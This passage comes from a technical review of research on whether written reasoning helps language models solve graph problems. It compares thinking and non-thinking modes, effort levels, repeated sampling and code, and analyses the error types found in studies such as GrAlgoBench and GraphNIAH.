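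The title's claim that a long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones also comes from this simplified model. It applies to "bridge" graphs, where each junction is connected to the next by a short route and a long one. A solver with too few lookups must get lucky at most of the junctions, so its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as junctions are added. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a transformer explores only one node's neighbourhood per step. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this, and the doubling construction shows that a network with enough layers and space could look much further.

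Their small trained models behaved much as the assumption predicts. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends. Some models learned to write only the shortest path, and others to write a depth-first search, which follows one route until it ends and then tries another. On graphs with five sections, the search model always found a valid route, while the shortest-path model scored 0%.

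The shortest-path model could not tell which route was short, so it effectively chose at random. There are three possible routes at the first junction and four at each later one, and only one is right. For d sections, the chance of success is:

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

The chance that a single sample gives a valid path is 1 in 48 for three sections and 1 in 768 for five. If a checker accepts any valid path among the samples and guesses when there is none, it would need about 110 samples for three sections and about 1,770 for five to reach 95% accuracy. The search model needs only one chain, though a longer one.

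Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, on a bridge graph with 34 nodes. They cut off the models' thinking at different lengths and forced an answer. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do clearly better than guessing, and voting over up to 64 chains helped only once individual chains had reached that point. The models used many of their early tokens to describe a general approach, so a chain cut off after 500 tokens doesn't show the best a model could do with 500 tokens, and the true minimum may be lower. The test also used only 32 relabelled copies of one graph.

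In these experiments, once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further improved accuracy less, and taking extra samples became the more efficient way to raise it.

### Why NP-hard problems remain hard

With polynomially many written steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. If it could solve every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the largest clique, then every problem in NP would be in P (P = NP), which most computer scientists believe is false.

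Written steps still help with these problems. A model can verify a proposed clique by checking that every pair of its nodes is connected, which takes only polynomially many steps. It can also search through every set of nodes in a small graph, but a graph with 50 nodes has about 10^15 sets, which is too many to write out. Better algorithms need far fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case.

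Li and colleagues allow a separate network for each input length, so their results need a slightly different conjecture. Such a family of networks could contain useful information about each length that no single algorithm could produce. Showing that the family can't solve NP-hard problems requires assuming that NP contains problems that no family of polynomial-size circuits can solve, which most theorists also believe.

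A model can still solve many NP-hard problems of moderate size, as Qwen3-32B did with cliques, and some problems in P remain impractical. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps is polynomial, but for 100 nodes it would need 10^20 tokens.

### From theorems to trained models

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. A transformer that writes out enough steps can run breadth-first search on any graph, yet DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed on long searches.

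Models sometimes learn a longer and better method by themselves during training. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a model to write direct paths without backtracking. When it took a wrong turn, it occasionally recovered and still reached the target. They repeatedly retrained it on its own successful attempts, and after four rounds its share of valid routes on bridge graphs with three sections had risen from 21% to 92%. Its chains grew longer as it improved.

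The theory does not explain one failure in He and colleagues' experiments. They trained models to write down only some of the running results, and none did better than guessing, apparently even when writing every second one. A four-layer network should easily combine two shuffles per step, since similar networks could follow about 30 without writing anything. So the necessary weights almost certainly exist, but training did not find them.

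The negative results have a similar gap. They concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give a size at which a particular model must fail. Taken literally, they also put a thinking model with a limit of 32,768 tokens back in TC0, because its limit does not grow with the graph. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off got most questions wrong when two nodes were only two edges apart, although two successive lookups are well within the capacity of a network with dozens of layers.

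The same effect is clearer in Qwen3-32B. He and colleagues described an object with 60 possible orientations, gave the model a table of what each rotation does, and asked for the final orientation after 4 to 16 rotations. With its full reasoning passage, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the passage, it never scored above 3%. Scores without the passage were just as low on two other sets of rotations, for which TC0 circuits can find the answer after any number of rotations. The limit on serial computation may therefore not be the reason for the low scores, although they are consistent with it.

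## Which errors thinking prevents and which remain

A limit on serial computation is only one possible reason models fail without thinking. To solve a graph problem, a model has to choose an algorithm, retrieve edges from the prompt, update a running state (such as a visited set or a total) and check the result. Thinking seems to make retrieval and updating more reliable, but most of the remaining errors still occur in these two steps, and the model can repeat them when it checks its work.

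### One overlooked street

Zhang and colleagues published a wrong answer that Qwen3-32B gave to a question about 15 London streets. The model had to count the streets exactly four edges from Westwell Road Approach. It chose breadth-first search, which suits the task.

| Distance from the start | Streets the model found | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

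The missing street is Cleveland Road, whose only edge leads to Ellison Road, three edges from the start. Ellison Road has seven neighbours, but the model listed six and left out Cleveland Road. It handled the other six correctly. The model then traced paths by hand as a final check, but it missed the same edge and answered 0 instead of 1.

### Labels for wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues collected wrong answers to find out which mistakes are common. They split each response at blank lines, Qwen2.5-72B merged the pieces into longer sections, and o3-mini labeled each section with one or more errors. Three postgraduate students reviewed a subset and found the labels consistent with their own judgment, but the paper gives no agreement rate.

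The labels cover three of the four kinds of work. A selection error is the choice of an unsuitable or needlessly slow algorithm. Memorization errors occur when the model adds or leaves out nodes or edges, so they correspond to retrieval. Execution errors include wrong updates, skipped elements and misjudged conditions. Another label, redundancy, covers needless repetition.

The table gives the shares for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. Two entries are calculated by assuming that the four shares add up to 100%.

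| Label | Search tasks | Greedy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Execution | 35.3% | 48.6% |
| Memorization | 21.5% (calculated) | over 21% |
| Redundancy | 37.7% | under 25% (calculated) |

With thinking on, the model usually chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. This fits the results on Tower of Hanoi, where models failed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt included the method. With thinking off, memorization errors made up to 42.6% of the labels.

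Redundancy labels make these shares harder to compare. Repetition does not by itself make an answer wrong, and under the paper's definition the label applies only to responses with a correct answer, yet the analysis covers only wrong ones. Without the redundancy labels, memorization errors would make up about 35% of the total on search tasks with thinking on (21.5 / 62.3). If responses without thinking contain little repetition, the extra redundancy labels could account for much of the apparent drop from 42.6% to 21.5%.

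### From shares to frequencies

Thinking also reduces the number of wrong answers, so the shares alone do not tell us how often each mistake happens. A rough frequency is:

mistakes per 100 graphs ≈ share of labels × wrong answers per 100 graphs

The table applies this to memorization errors on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, using Qwen3-32B's cons@8 scores.

| Task group | Wrong answers per 100 graphs, on / off | Memorization share, on / off | Memorization errors per 100 graphs, on / off |
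|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 31 / 65 | 21.5% / up to 42.6% | 7 / up to 28 |
| Greedy | 60 / 98 | over 21% / up to 42.6% | at least 13 / up to 42 |

The frequencies without thinking are upper limits because they assume a share of 42.6%, the highest reported. But even if the share on search tasks had been 21.5% in both modes, thinking would have halved these errors, from 14 per 100 graphs to 7.

With thinking on, models make about 11 execution errors per 100 graphs on search tasks and 29 on greedy tasks. Thinking probably reduced these errors too. If it hadn't, they would make up at most about 17% of the labels on search tasks without thinking and 30% on greedy tasks.

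These figures are only estimates, based on dividing each wrong answer among its labels and assuming that each type of error has the same share at every graph size, since Zhang and colleagues do not report which sizes the labelled answers came from. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, Qwen3-32B got more than 90% of the search problems wrong in both modes. Because both error rates were so high, thinking could have made memorization errors much rarer at that size only by lowering their share of the wrong answers.

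### Mistakes in the labels

All three annotated examples in the paper have problems. In the London example, a single missing edge received three labels, for memorization, omission and a misjudged condition. The last two count as execution errors. If this happened often, execution errors outnumber memorization errors partly because the consequences of a missing edge were counted as separate mistakes.

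In another example, the task is to find the total weight of the minimum spanning tree of 50 streets in Sydney. Qwen3-32B answered 217, but the correct total is 220. The annotations wrongly mark as a mistake the model's decision to skip the edge between Old Glenfield Road and Quarter Sessions Road. Both streets were already connected through Brushtail Court, so the edge would have closed a loop. The model also counted six edges of weight 3 when there are seven, a real mistake that the annotations miss.

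The remaining example asks for the heaviest triangle among 12 Wikipedia articles. The right answer is Italy (weight 9), Manuel Dallan (8) and October 15 (6), which total 23. Qwen3-32B found these three articles but confused them with another triangle and gave their total as 21. Later, it went through every pair of articles linked to Italy, reached the same triangle, dismissed it as "already considered" and answered 21. The annotations flag two false triangles, with totals of 19 and 18, that did not affect the answer, but not the mix-up that caused the error.

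Three examples are too few to establish how accurate the labels are overall, but they are reason enough not to read much into small differences between the shares.

### How useful are the model's checks?

Zhang and colleagues measured checking separately, in responses from QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They split each response at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", where models tend to be most uncertain about the next token. They then used Qwen2.5-72B to classify each piece as a check of earlier work, a change of strategy or neither, and to assess whether each check was effective. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the checks correctly identified an earlier error.

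Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent, ineffective checking is a main cause of overthinking. But a check may find nothing because the work is correct. If a model checks 100 steps and 10 of them are wrong, a perfect checker finds all 10 errors, yet only 10% of its checks are effective by this definition. A more useful measure would be the share of errors that the checks catch, which the paper does not report.

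The instructions given to Qwen2.5-72B also differ from the paper's definition. They require a check to effectively evaluate or verify the earlier text, but not to find an error. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many mistakes the models caught.

The models rarely continued for long after stating the right answer. In responses that contained it, an average of more than 88% of the tokens came before the end of its first statement, a higher share than on mathematics problems. Only explicit conclusions counted, so this share includes any checking a model did after working out the answer but before stating it.

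### Invented edges

A model can also invent edges that are not in the prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, a conventional model, to check graph colourings. GPT-4's typical mistake was to claim that an edge joined two nodes of the same colour when none did.

Reasoning models make similar mistakes. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested six of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, a follow-up to their colouring study. Most of the tests used 500 graphs with eight nodes and four colours, and each model attempted each graph five times in each of two wordings from the original study, one mathematical and one about friends.

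For nearly all the models, the most common error was calling a colourable graph impossible to colour. An invented edge can cause this error, so Heyman and Zylberberg searched for false edges in the models' reasoning, or in their explanations where the reasoning was hidden. They then tested whether the answer would have been right if those edges had been real. The results varied widely, as the table shows.

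| Model and wording | False "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Grok 3 Mini at low effort, mathematical | 143 | 17 (12%) |

The search could miss false edges, so the true shares may be higher. But a false edge in a response did not necessarily cause its wrong answer. Many other responses contained one and still ended correctly, sometimes because the model corrected the mistake.

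The models most often invented an edge between the last two nodes. In the mathematical wording, where the nodes were numbered from 0 to 7, this was the edge between 6 and 7. In the other wording, it was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list.

Heyman and Zylberberg used this pattern for a test that depends only on the final answers. They generated colourable graphs that lacked the edge 6–7 and would become impossible to colour if it were added. Almost every model made more errors on these graphs than on other colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges. This is good evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers, although the selected graphs may have been harder to colour. Renumbering the nodes of the same graphs so that the missing edge was 0–1 instead of 6–7 would separate the two explanations.

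The follow-up also undermines Heyman and Zylberberg's original explanation that reasoning models make errors mainly because they have difficulty with backtracking. Graphs that required more backtracking tended to have more edges. When the researchers compared graphs with the same number of edges, they found that o1-mini and R1 usually made fewer errors on those that required more backtracking, but they do not know why.

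More thinking reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. At high effort, o3-mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts with the mathematical wording and two errors with the other wording. On graphs with 12 nodes and six colours, it made errors again, at a rate of no more than a few percent. In most of its false "impossible" answers, it had again invented edges that would have made the answer correct.

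The study did not run any model with thinking off, so it cannot show whether thinking makes invented edges more or less common. It also did not check for forgotten edges, which are harder to detect in text and may matter more in large graphs. On long path searches, R1 often concluded that no path existed because it had missed an edge.

### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals to study why writing steps would make retrieval more reliable. Their task was simpler than graph search. They scattered sentences such as "Seoul received a score of 86" through essays and asked how many such records the text contained. With thinking off, the model had to answer with only the total.

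Across 12 comparisons, 10 of them with the same weights in both modes, thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without thinking fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Thinking helped most with many records, but accuracy with thinking also fell when the passages were long.

The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier text. A head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read. Shan and colleagues scored how broadly each head covered the records just before the model gave its total:

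broad score = M × exp(H) / N

Here N is the number of records, M is the share of the head's attention that falls on them, and exp(H) is the effective number of records that share this attention. If 60% of a head's attention is spread equally over ten records, its score is 0.6 × 10 / 10 = 0.6. If the same 60% falls on just one of the ten, its score is 0.06.

Without thinking, the highest-scoring attention heads gathered information from most of the records at once. With thinking on, the models listed the records in their reasoning, and certain heads concentrated on the next record just before the model wrote it. In one example with ten records, about 90% of one Qwen3-8B head's attention to the records went to the next one.

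Shan and colleagues tested whether the models relied on these heads by setting the heads' output to zero in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

| Model and mode | Heads removed | Effect measured | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking off | 32 | change in the total, relative to the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% |
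| Gemma, thinking off | 6 | change in the total, relative to the true count | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen, thinking on | 128 | rise in failures to name the next record | 60 points | 10 points |
| Gemma, thinking on | 6 | rise in failures to name the next record | 80 points | 6.7 points |

The selected heads clearly matter for retrieval in both modes. Their role in the final count with thinking on is less certain. Removing them made every final count wrong, but removing random heads also raised the failure rate by 37 percentage points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma. The heads stayed off for the rest of the response, so some of the failures could come from general damage to the model. The tests with thinking on also used only ten cases per model.

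Qwen seems to have had many spare heads. It still named the next record in at least nine of ten cases with 64 of the selected heads removed, and failed in most cases only when 128 were removed. Removing a single head from Gemma reduced its success to one case in ten.

Once a model had written its list, it no longer needed the original records. Shan and colleagues erased the model's internal information about either the records in the prompt or the reasoning passage, then asked for the total. Erasing the records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the passage reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

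This reliance on notes may help explain why models don't correct edges they have invented or left out. If a model mainly reads its own list of edges, later steps will repeat any mistake in that list unless the model rereads the prompt. Heyman and Zylberberg similarly suggest that models may not distinguish well enough between the prompt and their own reasoning. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by erasing the original edges from a graph problem.

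### From counting to graph search

Counting resembles the simplest graph tasks, such as finding a node's degree, which requires counting the edges that include it. Shan and colleagues also tested counting only the records in a given category, which is closer to finding a degree because the model has to ignore similar records. Thinking raised accuracy from 32% to 96% for Qwen and from 30% to 62% for Gemma.

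A path search is harder than the counting task, partly because the next edge of a path can be anywhere in a shuffled list, while the next record to count is the next one in the text. Models that followed long chains became nearly perfect when Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the edges in path order, so the counting task may leave out much of the difficulty of retrieval in graphs.

The tasks also differ in the state they require. A counter needs one number, or just the place of the last record in the text, but breadth-first search needs a visited set and a frontier. Shan and colleagues found that information about progress guides the next lookup. When they copied the model's internal state from one item in its list to the item before it, Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. But the copied state also contained the record's name, so the model may have been continuing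 from that record rather than from a count. Shan and colleagues leave search and branching to future work.

A single lookup can fail when the text is long enough. In 100,000-token passages with one record, Qwen3-32B found the right total in 22 of 30 cases without thinking and in 14 of 30 with it. Twelve of the 16 failures with thinking on reached the 4,096-token limit, mostly because the model was repeating itself.

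The counting results also do not directly explain the gap in GrAlgoBench, because a model with thinking off could still write worked steps there. When Shan and colleagues switched thinking off but asked for a list of the records before the total, Qwen3-8B got both the list and the total fully right for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma for 229. The lists relied on the same kind of targeted lookup as the reasoning passages. The contrast between broad and targeted retrieval therefore applies best to tests that require an answer without worked steps. It may help explain DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on chains of equalities, if the model answered those questions with a single word.

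## More effort, repeated attempts and code compared

With thinking off, a user can get more computation from a model by asking for a list before the total. A user can also raise the reasoning effort, ask the same question several times or have the model write a program. These options use different amounts of computation and correct different mistakes. Testing several effort levels could show whether a little thinking brings most of the benefit. Most of the comparisons so far cannot show this, because they compare no thinking with only one fixed amount.

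### From no thinking to a lot of it

Liu's tests on drawings of graphs cover the whole range for one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and part of it for another. The models had to count structures such as spanning trees, for which a fast algorithm exists, and simple paths between two corners, for which no fast algorithm is known. The last column of the table gives the answer size at which accuracy falls to 50%.

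| Model | Thinking level | Mean tokens | Accuracy, fast algorithm | Accuracy, no known fast algorithm | Answer size at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | minimal | 1,800 | 29% | 26% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | low | 7,000 | 47% | 41% | 160 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | high | 25,400 | 68% | 57% | 8,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 5,700 | 69% | 67% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 13,200 | 86% | 78% | 32,000 |
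| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 27,400 | 92% | 83% | 1.3 million |

At the minimal level, Gemini 3.6 Flash used no thinking tokens but could still write steps in its answer, so its first two rows roughly compare thinking off with thinking on. Going from minimal to low multiplied the tokens by 3.9 and the manageable answer by 10, and going from low to high multiplied them by a further 3.6 and about 50, respectively. Accuracy also rose at least as much in the second step as in the first, so a little thinking did not bring most of the benefit.

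Across 14 combinations of model and thinking level, using ten times the tokens multiplies the size of the answer a model can manage by an estimated factor of about 1,000, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 25,000. The accuracy figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high level may be too favourable because they leave out calls that returned nothing at first, and 23% of its calls at that level returned only when Liu ran them again.

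### Searching citations

More effort helped much less in a test from October 2026. For *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) built graphs from real citations among papers published since April 2026, too recently for the tested models to have seen them in training. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge. The model reads the papers' titles, authors and reference lists, shuffled among unrelated text such as Wikipedia passages or source code. It then has to follow citations, in either direction, from one paper to others. Prompts in the effort test average about 171,000 tokens, and citation records make up about 30% of the words.

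The three kinds of question ask whether a given paper is reachable, which of four papers is reachable, and how many papers are reachable in total. Each connected component has 100 to 250 papers and no loops, so only one path connects any two of its papers. A model that overlooks one citation on that path has no other route to the target.

The effort test used the same 100 questions at each level. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at low effort, 75% at medium and 66% at high. Qwen3.5-35B scored about 40% at all three levels. Each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so Gemini's rise and fall could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the GPT-5.6 family, rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high. That gain is probably real, because Luna answered ten more questions correctly at high effort and still got right every question it had got right at low effort. If effort made no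 difference, all ten changes would go in the same direction only about once in 500 tests.

Luna's gain at high effort took eight times as many output tokens and 4.7 times as long, but cost only 30% more because most of the cost comes from the long prompt. At list prices, those figures imply about 1,300 output tokens per question at low effort and 10,000 at high. 1,300 tokens are probably too few to list the titles of 100 papers, let alone search all their references.

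The mix of questions also makes the effect look smaller. Of the 100 questions, 39 asked for a count, and Luna and the Qwen3.5 models never got a count right in Tran and Saparov's other experiments, which were all at low effort. If Luna also failed every count at high effort, its accuracy on the other 61 questions rose from 62% to 79%.

### Models that answer "no" too soon

On a separate set of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which had the answer "yes", Luna answered "no" 84 times and Qwen3.5-35B 86 times. Both models got every question right when the answer was "no", but when it was "yes", Luna was right only 32% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B only 28%. When the path contained 16 or more papers, even the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol almost always answered "no". DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same bias on chains of equalities with thinking off, so some thinking is not enough to remove it.

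A model that overlooks a citation could wrongly answer "no", but Tran and Saparov also found evidence that the models stop searching early. On the multiple-choice questions, where one of the four papers was always reachable, Luna scored 68% and Qwen3.5-35B scored 72%. They then added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, and changed nothing else. The scores fell to 14% and 15%, and the two models each chose the new option on about 85 of the 100 questions. Both models also wrote about half as many tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 97%, and the length of its responses did not change.

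The amount of thinking depends on more than the effort setting. Two of the models searched less when the question gave them an easy way to stop, even though the graphs and the effort setting were the same in both versions of the test.

### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests used Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same three effort levels. From low to high effort, its accuracy rose by 16 to 23 points on the drawings but did not clearly change on the citations, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference in results.

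The more likely reason is that models need thinking for different work in each test. At low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash already copied 88% of the grid drawings without a mistake. The remaining work was mostly a long calculation, and extra tokens let a model carry out more of its steps. In the citation graphs, each step is easy, but the model has to find the right reference among some 260 reference lists. A model that has overlooked a citation can write thousands more tokens without returning to it.

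The amount of unrelated text seems to matter less. When Tran and Saparov lengthened the prompts from 200,000 tokens to 922,000, Gemini's score fell from 71% to 60% and Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the test at the longest length had only 50 questions.

Counting questions about drawings also have no equivalent of "none of these", so a model cannot stop early with a plausible default answer. The drawings range from trivial to hopeless, with answers from 1 to more than a trillion, so some are always near the level of difficulty where more thinking decides whether the model answers correctly. A fairer comparison would put the citation graphs in short prompts without unrelated text, vary their size over a similarly wide range and report each kind of question separately.

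### Effort labels and actual tokens

A higher effort setting does not always produce more thinking. In *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported scores on lineage-bench, a set of logic problems about family trees. All the scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small test of 40 problems per size. The user also published the mean number of tokens for graphs with 64 people.

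| Model | Effort | Tokens, 64 people | Score, 64 people | Score, 128 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | low | 1,865 | 87.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | medium | 3,362 | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | high | 6,731 | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 938 | 40% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 2,181 | 77.5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 2,070 | 82.5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | extra high | 4,609 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 wrote no more at high effort than at medium and scored about the same. At extra-high effort, it wrote twice as much and solved every problem. Testing only medium and high would have wrongly suggested that more thinking does not help GPT-5.2, because the model did not think more at high effort.

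GPT-5.1 wrote twice as much at high effort as at medium, but its score at medium was already near the maximum. On problems with eight people, every model had a perfect score at every effort level. More effort, like switching thinking on, helps most on problems that are slightly too hard for the model at the lower level.

More effort did not always raise scores. In a later run, GPT-5.4 scored 90% on the 128-person graphs at high effort and 75% at extra high. The difference is six problems out of 40, which could be due to chance.

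### Eight attempts at the same graph

Repeated attempts use extra computation in parallel instead of in one long chain of reasoning. GrAlgoBench shows how much they could help Qwen3-32B by reporting both pass@8, the share of problems where at least one of eight attempts is correct, and cons@8, the share where the majority vote is correct. Dividing cons@8 by pass@8 gives roughly how often the vote picks the correct answer when at least one attempt has found it.

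| Nodes | Thinking on: cons@8 / pass@8 | Ratio | Thinking off: cons@8 / pass@8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 98% / 100% | 0.98 | 76% / 94% | 0.81 |
| 16–30 | 85% / 98% | 0.87 | 43% / 75% | 0.57 |
| 31–50 | 63% / 87% | 0.72 | 23% / 57% | 0.40 |
| 51–80 | 39% / 72% | 0.54 | 11% / 41% | 0.28 |
| 81–120 | 27% / 59% | 0.46 | 8% / 32% | 0.25 |
| 121–160 | 20% / 47% | 0.43 | 7% / 27% | 0.26 |

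The figures for 51–80 nodes are averages of the nine separate task results.

On graphs of 16 to 30 nodes, the model without thinking reached the right answer in at least one of eight attempts (pass@8) on 75% of problems, but its consensus answer across the eight (cons@8) was right on only 43%. With thinking, the figures were 98% and 85%. Switching off thinking lowered cons@8 by 42 points but pass@8 by only 23, so the non-thinking model can often produce the right answer but does not do so consistently.

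The model was inconsistent in almost the same way with thinking on, but on larger graphs. Its scores of 39% and 72% at 51–80 nodes are close to the non-thinking scores of 43% and 75% at 16–30 nodes, and its scores at 81–120 nodes are close to the non-thinking scores at 31–50. Thinking seems to raise the graph size at which attempts start to disagree, just as it raises the size at which accuracy falls.

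Pass@8 also gives too much credit for guesses. If a model is right with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − q)^8

A model that picks at random among five plausible clique sizes has q = 0.2, so it scores 83% on pass@8 without solving anything. Results on the separate tasks suggest that guessing raises pass@8 scores in practice. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes with thinking off, pass@8 was 84% for the largest number of edges at a node and 66% for the diameter, both usually small whole numbers. It was 13% for the minimum spanning tree, whose total weight can run into the hundreds.

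On the smaller graphs, even a perfect method for picking the right answer from eight non-thinking attempts would have scored lower than a simple vote among eight thinking attempts: 75% versus 85% at 16–30 nodes, and 57% versus 63% at 31–50. On graphs of more than 80 nodes, the perfect method would have scored slightly higher than the thinking vote, but users have no such method when the answer is a bare number. Their best option is a vote, which was far more accurate with thinking on at every graph size.

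### Attempts that share a mistake

More attempts help only if the attempts differ. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off on the equality task, using graphs of 144 variables. They gave it five attempts at each question and scored it on pass@5. Five attempts at a temperature of 0.8 gave the lowest error rate, but the rate remained high for graphs near the density at which they become connected.

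This failure is striking because five random guesses on a yes-or-no question would nearly always include the right answer. If a model is wrong with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt, all five fail 59% of the time. V3.2 must therefore have repeatedly given the same wrong answer, which fits its tendency to answer "no". A majority vote would make such a model worse, because the majority is usually wrong. Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved that many short chains cannot always replace a long one, which is another reason to expect little from voting here.

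Liu made the mistakes differ by rotating the drawing between readings. Gemini 3.8 Flash had to copy the edges from 96 large grid drawings. In one procedure, it read the same upright drawing twice, and in another, it read the drawing once upright and once rotated by 90 degrees. In both, it settled each disagreement between the readings by looking at an enlarged view of the two nodes in question. The model copied 57 of the 96 grids exactly with the first procedure and 86 with the second. The two upright readings had 113 missed edges in common, while the upright and rotated readings had only 7.

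The comparison is somewhat biased against plain repetition, because Liu used a temperature of zero, at which repeated readings of the same picture are nearly identical. But varying the input between attempts should help with text too. Shuffling the edge list or renaming the nodes before each attempt would probably improve a vote more than sampling again from an unchanged prompt.

### Writing a program

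When a model uses code, it writes out the calculation and a computer runs it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three GrAlgoBench tasks. The table gives Qwen3-32B's pass@8 and cons@8 scores on the largest graphs, which have 121 to 160 nodes.

| Task | In text | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-weight triangle | 60% / 42% | 92% / 88% |
| Distance-k | 36% / 10% | 97% / 97% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0% / 0% | 88% / 84% |

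On minimum spanning trees, eight attempts with thinking never produced a right answer in text, while code solved most of the graphs. Switching to code also raised pass@k on this task from 0% to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 100% for GPT-5 mini. Repeated attempts agreed with each other much more when they used code. On distance-k, Qwen3-32B settled on the right answer for about a quarter of the problems it could solve in text, and for all of those it could solve with code.

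Code can also use fewer tokens than thinking. On Liu's drawings, Gemini 3.8 Flash at the low level answered 63% of the questions correctly in text and 93% with code, using an average of 1,700 tokens with code. At the high level, it answered about 90% correctly in text using 27,400 tokens, though on a smaller set of questions.

The model still has to get the graph into the program. GraphGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of graphs with up to 10,000 nodes, compares text with two kinds of code. In one, the graph is in the prompt, and in the other, the program reads it from a file. The table averages the scores of six model families.

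| Nodes | Text | Code, graph in the prompt | Code, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| 100 | 39% | 52% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 23% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 14% | 46% |

At 10 nodes, it makes no difference where the graph is stored. At 1,000 nodes, code is barely better than text unless the program reads the graph from a file. Wang and colleagues attribute the last column's drop at 10,000 nodes mainly to programs that run out of time or memory.

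The scores in the middle column may even be too high, because the models copied the graph correctly only 54.5% of the time. Across all models, code with the graph in the prompt averaged 39% when only the solving function had to be correct, and 24.5% when the model's copy of the graph also had to be correct. Gemma 4 did worse with this kind of code than in text (36% against 47%), but reached 74% when the program could read a file.

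The same bottleneck appears when graphs are presented as drawings. On grids of 49 to 100 nodes, none of the Gemini configurations Liu tested solved any of the 60 problems in text. With code, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 57 when given an exact edge list, but only 6 when it had to read the picture and write the program in one step.

### Planning or execution?

When a model solves a graph problem with code, it chooses the algorithm and the computer executes it. Comparing answers in text and with code could therefore show whether thinking improves the choice of algorithm or its execution. The cleanest test would run one model with thinking on and off, both in text and with code. The program would read the graph from a file so that the model could not make mistakes copying it. If the gap between thinking on and off nearly disappeared with code, thinking would mainly help with execution. If a large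 gap remained, thinking would also help the model choose a method and code it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues report code results for Qwen3-32B but not for its non-thinking mode, so overall their results cover only three of the four conditions. In their analysis of wrong answers, mistakes in carrying out an algorithm far outnumber poor choices of algorithm, which suggests that execution is the main difficulty.

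Liu's results support the same conclusion. The fast way to count spanning trees is to calculate a determinant, a number computed from a table that records which nodes share an edge. When the models wrote code, they used this method without being told to. But when they worked in text, they got none of 288 attempts right on grids of 36 nodes. Naming the relevant theorem or algorithm in the prompt changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by at most 8 points on every task but one, where the hint described a step-by-step procedure the model could follow. The models evidently knew a suitable method but could not finish the calculation.

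Models without a thinking mode provide a rougher check. In GraphGym, the Llama models' accuracy when answering in text fell from 36% on graphs with 10 nodes to 11% on graphs with 1,000. When they used code and a file, it fell only from 58% to 53%. These models could therefore write programs that worked nearly as well on large graphs as on small ones without a thinking passage.

But those programs still failed on 42% of the smallest graphs, which require almost no calculation. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 14%. Better planning during its thinking could explain some of the difference, though the models also differ in size and training.

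Planning probably matters more on unfamiliar problems. Standard graph problems often need only a call to an existing Python library, and the strongest models solved almost 98% of them with code on graphs of 10 nodes. They solved 73% to 85% of less standard problems based on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. A test of code with thinking off should include less standard problems, because a model may be able to recall the standard solutions without planning.
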